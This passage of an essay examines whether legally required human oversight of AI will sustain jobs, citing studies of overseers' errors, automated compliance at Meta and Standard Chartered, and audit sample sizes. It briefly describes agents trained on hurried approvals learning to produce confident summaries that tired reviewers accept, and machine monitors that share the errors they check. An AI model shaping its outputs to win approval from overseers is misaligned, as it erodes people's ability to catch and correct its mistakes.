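The rules served the firemen well, since thirty-five years is most of a working life. They did much less for people who had lost other work. The railroads hired some new firemen while the rules lasted, but the arbitrators mainly protected men with long service. Supporters of the job also argued that it trained firemen to be engineers. AI oversight jobs could similarly teach beginners a profession, but only if employers gave them real work.

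### Whether overseers catch errors

Legally required oversight jobs are easier to defend if they make people safer. In a 2022 survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green argued that the policies can make matters worse by legitimizing flawed systems and giving the public a false sense of security.

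Later evidence mostly supports Green. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding AI improved performance by about half a standard deviation when the person was better, but adding a person lowered performance by about the same amount when the AI was better.

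Most of these experiments used simple systems from before today's language models, and results varied widely. AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so the unfavorable case has probably become more common. In one experiment with GPT-4, now an old model, doctors scored a median of 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with its help and 74 percent without it, while the model scored 92 percent by itself.

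People can fail as overseers by trusting AI too much or too little. In a study of mammograms, radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions. The drop was smaller among more experienced radiologists. In another study, radiologists gave too little weight to accurate AI predictions, so the predictions did not improve their average performance.

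Overseeing AI may also erode the skills it requires. A study of 19 experienced endoscopists measured how often they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when working without AI. The rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after their clinics introduced AI assistance. Critics replied that the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, did not decline significantly. The study doesn't establish skill loss, but it is a reason to look for it in other jobs.

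Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer," is worse with agents. An agent takes many steps quickly and repeatedly asks for permission, until the user approves requests without reading them. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it can learn to produce confident summaries and simple-looking plans that tired people accept.

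One reply is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives users a document to evaluate, while users of an agent have to authorize actions in the middle of a running plan. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but long-term evidence does not yet show whether people will manage it.

### Better conditions for overseers

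Mitchell and colleagues do not conclude that human oversight is hopeless. They propose changes to the software and to the job, including:

- asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's
- planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them
- enforcing breaks, and rotating people between tasks
- having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI
- choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output, and removing targets that reward speed.

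Research on aviation, medicine and older software supports many of these ideas, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work with agents. Some also have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that people may dislike software designed to keep them from relying on it too much.

Better working conditions for reviewers would also create jobs. If reviewers spent one day a week working without AI and took a 15-minute break every hour, they would review for 60 percent of their time (0.8 × 0.75). The same number of cases would then require two-thirds more reviewers, or about 47,000 instead of 28,000. Doubling the time for each review would raise the total to about 93,000. Other proposals would reduce the number of reviewers needed, by having them review related actions in one batch or by letting software check whatever does not need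 human judgment.

### Writing a rule for jobs or for safety

The two purposes of an oversight law lead to different rules. A legislature that wants to preserve jobs would require one person per machine and ask for few qualifications, so that as many people as possible could do the work. The California truck bills come close to this, although they would have required a driver. Most of these workers would have little to do for hours at a time, like an operator in a reliable truck. People are bad at this kind of work because their attention fades when they monitor something that rarely fails.

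A legislature that wants to prevent errors would focus on the cases where human review can help. It would require fewer overseers, but they would have expertise, time and the authority to stop the system. Article 26 of the EU AI Act is closer to this model, though it sets no minimum time for a review. Regulators would also need a way to tell whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that clear standards for effective oversight are still difficult to define.

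Margondai and colleagues want oversight laws to set performance standards, such as the share of errors that people and machines together must catch, instead of staffing requirements. Performance standards are better for safety, but they do not protect jobs, because a company could meet them by hiring skilled reviewers or improving its software and would choose whichever was cheaper.

Rotterdam faced a similar choice with its city wardens and planned to replace them with fewer officers who could issue fines. A legislature could avoid part of the conflict by limiting each reviewer's caseload, which would make reviews more careful and require more reviewers. In health insurance, however, those reviewers would be doctors and nurses, who are not the people AI has displaced so far.

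## Automated monitoring and compliance

Caseload caps protect reviewers only where legislatures set them. Elsewhere, employers can give the checking to machines, and if enough do, the fourth premise, that AI oversight will remain human work on a large scale, will be false. Companies began automating monitoring decades before language models existed. Since 2025, some have been cutting risk and compliance staff as software takes over routine reviews.

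### Trip recorders

In the 1980s American trucking companies began fitting their trucks with trip recorders, on-board computers that logged speed and idling time. Bowles and Jayadev, drawing on research by the economists Baker and Hubbard, explain that companies paid the running costs, which rise more and more steeply with speed, while their drivers preferred to drive fast and take longer breaks. Drivers who owned their trucks paid for their own fuel and wear, so they drove more economically. That let them compete with company fleets on the routes where the interests of companies and employed drivers differed most.

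A company with on-board recorders could write speed into a driver's contract and check it after every trip. Employed drivers slowed down, and owner-drivers lost a significant share of the market. Some other on-board computers helped dispatchers coordinate deliveries, but the recorders gave the company no information until the truck came back. They were useful only for monitoring, so better monitoring almost certainly caused the changes.

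In Bowles and Jayadev's model, a recorder has the same effect as extra supervisors because it makes drivers more likely to be penalized for careless driving. Cheaper monitoring also spread to more drivers as company fleets took over work that owner-drivers had done. But the jobs that moved to the companies were driving jobs, and a manager who reads logs can check many more drivers than one who rides along.

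In the economy as a whole, supervisors were a larger share of the labor force in 2002 than in 1979. Trucking is too small to have much effect on that share, and a device that records speed can't judge a sales pitch or a legal memo. Language models can read memos, messages and code, so they could automate a much larger part of what supervisors and reviewers do.

### Risk reviews at Meta

Meta used to require human assessors to approve nearly every new feature before release, checking for risks such as privacy violations, harm to minors and the spread of false information. In 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments.

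Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements to meet. The team itself then confirms that it has met them. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team asks for feedback. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that the company was also considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

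In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that automated reviews had made compliance "more accurate and reliable". As a result, Protti wrote, "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did."

Fewer than 100 people may have lost their employment, because some were moving to other jobs, according to New York Times sources cited in CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. Meta had 75,945 employees that June (Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*), so the cut affected about one employee in 760. The share of compliance staff cut would be more informative, but Meta does not seem to have published how many it employs.

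The case may also be weak evidence about AI. *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a post on the compliance blog Radical Compliance, points out that Protti's memo referred to automation and not specifically to AI. Meta hired heavily early in the decade, laid off many people in 2023 and then hired again, so it may have been tidying up processes that had grown too fast. That is a fair reading of the memo alone, but five months earlier NPR had described an AI system taking over these decisions, so AI probably played some part.

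Meta made these cuts while under a regulator's order. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle with the US Federal Trade Commission over violations of an earlier privacy agreement. The settlement requires strict privacy controls and independent audits every other year until 2039. In Radical Compliance's view, the teams that lost jobs were the ones responsible for meeting these terms. The order makes some positions compulsory, according to CPO Magazine, but evidently not all. A rule that requires a company to check its products guarantees jobs only if it also requires people to do the checking.

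### Standard Chartered's plan

Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does much of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, announced a far larger reduction in May 2026, saying it would cut more than 15 percent of its corporate functions roles by 2030. Li (2026), reporting for Reuters, put the bank's support staff at about 51,000 of its 80,000 employees, which makes the cut more than 7,000 jobs. The Next Web's *Standard Chartered will cut 7,800 back-office jobs to 'the machines' by 2030* (2026) gives a higher figure.

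Reports differ on whether the plan covers compliance staff. According to The Next Web, chief executive Bill Winters listed human resources, risk and compliance among the affected functions. That list does not appear in the speech by Winters that Standard Chartered (2026) published. In another transcript from the same event (Standard Chartered, 2026), the bank's chief operating officer, Tanuj Kapilashrami, described the affected group as "technology, operations, all of our support areas".

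Risk and compliance probably count as support areas, so the plan most likely covers them. But as Kapilashrami describes it, the plan does not commit the bank to cutting 15 percent of each function, and most of the reductions could fall on technology and operations. The bank might therefore cut at most 7,800 checkers, and probably far fewer.

The bank intends to automate checking. Noelle Eder, its head of technology and operations, told investors that regulation and controls take up significant capacity across the organization. Eder wants the bank's AI platform to turn controls into code, monitor them automatically, adapt to new rules, and handle routine validation and approvals. An automated process has already replaced the 18 manual approvals once needed to release new software to clients.

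Winters added that the bank had invested massively in financial crime compliance over the past 10 to 15 years and its compliance infrastructure was now "very, very solid". If other banks are at the same stage, part of the growth in compliance jobs since 2002 may have come from building systems that now need fewer people to run.

Winters called the changes "job role reductions in favour of the machines" and spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital". A day later he wrote to staff to calm them, according to Reuters' *StanChart CEO seeks to reassure staff over 'lower value human capital' comment* (2026). A spokesperson told Human Resources Online's *Standard Chartered plans 15% cut to corporate functions roles* (2026) that growth in client-facing work would offset some of the cuts, and added, "we will reskill where we can but not everyone will be."

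This is a plan, and companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in cuts they would have made anyway. According to TheStreet, Deutsche Bank analysts predicted in January that such "AI redundancy washing" would be a significant feature of 2026. Bankers also disagree about what is coming. *From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026) describes a senior banker who insisted, hours after Winters spoke, that the industry would see no jobs cull. Other forecasts put losses as high as 20 percent of banking jobs.

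The cut is about 3 percent of support jobs a year, and the bank expects to make part of it by not replacing people who leave. This spares current employees but removes openings for outsiders, including graduates and workers displaced by AI elsewhere.

### Moderators and guards

Meta is also moving content moderation toward AI. In a 2025 report quoted by NPR, Meta described language models as "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". The models remove posts from the human review queue when Meta is highly confident that the posts break no rules. Meta said this lets reviewers concentrate on posts more likely to be violations.

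Suppose moderators review a million posts a month and the models clear 600,000 of them. Meta could use the freed time to review 600,000 posts that would otherwise go unreviewed, or it could employ 60 percent fewer moderators. It had recently ended its fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hate speech, so it seems unlikely to want much more moderation. The remaining moderators would also have a worse job, because a larger share of the posts they see would be harmful.

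It is hard to tell whether the total number of moderators is falling, because the platforms' published counts can't simply be added up.

Guarding is easier to measure, and AI cameras are one reason official forecasts show so little growth in American guard jobs.

Cameras and patrol robots compete with on-site guards on cost. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, which costs about $162,000 at the median American guard's wage. If ten warehouses replace their night guards with cameras and software that alerts one person in a control room when something moves, nine of the ten night posts disappear, although some warehouses may still pay for a patrol to respond to alarms. Cameras can't remove a drunk customer or give first aid, so guards who deal with the public are less likely to be replaced than guards who mainly watch.

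So far the effect on total employment is small. American guard numbers have risen again since the pandemic, and South Africa's are still growing.

### Whether cheaper checks create more work for people

Automated review could also increase the amount of human checking. If the cost of a check falls from several dollars to a cent, a firm that used to check only a few cases can check every one and give people those that can't be settled automatically.

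Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a year, and its staff check 1 percent of them, or 100,000. The bank then buys software that screens every payment and sends the suspicious ones to staff. Staff now have 50,000 payments to check if the software flags 0.5 percent, and 200,000 if it flags 2 percent. If each case takes as long as before, automation adds human work only when the software flags a larger share of payments than staff used to check. But the flagged cases are likely to be harder, which helps employment. If each takes three times as long, the software has to flag only a third of 1 percent of payments to keep staff as busy as before.

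The result is very different where people used to check nearly everything, as at Meta. If software does 90 percent of the assessments and the rest take twice as long, human work falls to a fifth of its previous level. Meta would then need to assess five times as many projects to keep the same staff. Faster approval may lead product teams to launch more features, but the company cut jobs within months.

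Automated screening is therefore most likely to create jobs where firms have done little checking, and to eliminate them where people already check nearly every case, as they do in many legally required reviews. Those review jobs are especially at risk if legislators let machines do the work.

Standard Chartered's figures also suggest that growth in the volume of work won't make up for automation. The bank says its operations staff now process 30 percent more per full-time employee than a couple of years ago. At constant volume, it could do the work with 23 percent fewer people (1 / 1.3 = 0.77), so volume would have to grow by 30 percent to keep everyone employed.

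The bank's targets point to growth without much hiring. It wants income to grow by 5 to 7 percent a year from 2025 to 2028, and income per employee to rise by about 20 percent by 2028. If both targets start from 2025, total income would grow by 16 to 23 percent, and the number of employees in 2028 would be between 0.96 (1.05³ / 1.20) and 1.02 (1.07³ / 1.20) times the 2025 level. Fewer of them would work in the back office and more would deal with clients. Kapilashrami described the aim as "decoupling volume growth in our businesses from headcount growth".

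The longer history of compliance work gives more support to the idea that automation and jobs can grow together. The number of American compliance officers outside government grew rapidly after 2002, even as banks automated routine work. New rules kept adding work, and the software of the time could match a name against a list but could not judge whether a customer's explanation made sense. AI can increasingly make such judgments, so jobs may not keep growing alongside automation.

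Total employment of American compliance officers doesn't yet show a clear change in trend. The latest official count is for 2025, too early to reflect anything employers did in 2026. A smaller household survey shows a recent fall, but that may be chance.

Company announcements can't settle the question either. Meta's cut equals about one in every 4,400 American compliance officers, and many of Standard Chartered's support staff work in cities such as Bengaluru, Tianjin and Warsaw. Hiring may also change before layoffs do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 32,700 openings for compliance officers each year. If employers filled a tenth fewer of them, about 3,300 fewer people would be hired each year without any company announcing a cut.

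### Errors that machine reviewers miss

The strongest reason to keep human reviewers is that an AI reviewer can make the same mistakes as the AI it reviews. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 50 of every 1,000 contracts it drafts. If a second system misses one error in ten, 5 contracts still contain an error after review. But if both systems learned from similar text and misread the same law, the reviewer might miss six errors in ten, leaving 30 contracts with errors. The company would not notice the difference until customers complained.

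A reviewer can also fail because it has poor information. Meta's system judges a project from answers the product team supplies, so it may miss risks the team overlooked or left out. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger also said that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, which gives them little reason to look for problems.

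Meta replied that it audits the automated decisions. Audits are useful work for people, but they create few jobs because the sample size needed depends very little on how many decisions the system makes. To estimate an error rate of around 3 percent to within one percentage point, an auditor needs a random sample of about 1,100 decisions, whether the system made 100,000 or 100 million. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes 110 hours, or about three weeks' work for one person.

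Auditors need larger samples to find rarer errors. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error of a type that occurs once in 100,000 decisions, they need to check about 300,000 decisions, which would take 17 people one year. They would have to repeat the work for each system, and perhaps for each major update. The need for auditors therefore grows much more with the number of systems in use than with the amount of work those systems do. An audit also only estimates how often a system fails, and does not correct errors outside the sample.

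AI companies are trying to build better machine monitors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) reports that an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models has had some success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its own models in production, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

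This is a good reason to keep other safeguards, including people, for now. It is a weaker reason to expect lasting jobs, because the team has shifted its focus toward safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The monitors might improve a great deal before a graduate who trains as an overseer today gains much experience.

Liability also limits automation. A court can't fine an AI system, so someone else has to answer for its mistakes. For this kind of reason, when Standard Chartered hires employees in Singapore and India, AI agents coordinate the paperwork but people make the final decision on risk.

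A person can be responsible for a decision without checking it. A bank's chief risk officer answers for many thousands of decisions made by other people and can answer for software's decisions in the same way. Meta's settlement binds it until 2039 whether people or machines do the reviews, and the company still chose to employ fewer people.

Better software also weakens the financial case for human review as protection against liability. Suppose a company's automated system, including its machine reviewer, makes a million decisions a year and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong. Having people check every decision at $4 each would cost $4 million. Even if they caught all 5,000 errors, the company would save money only if each error cost it more than $800. If better software cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, that figure would rise to $4,000.
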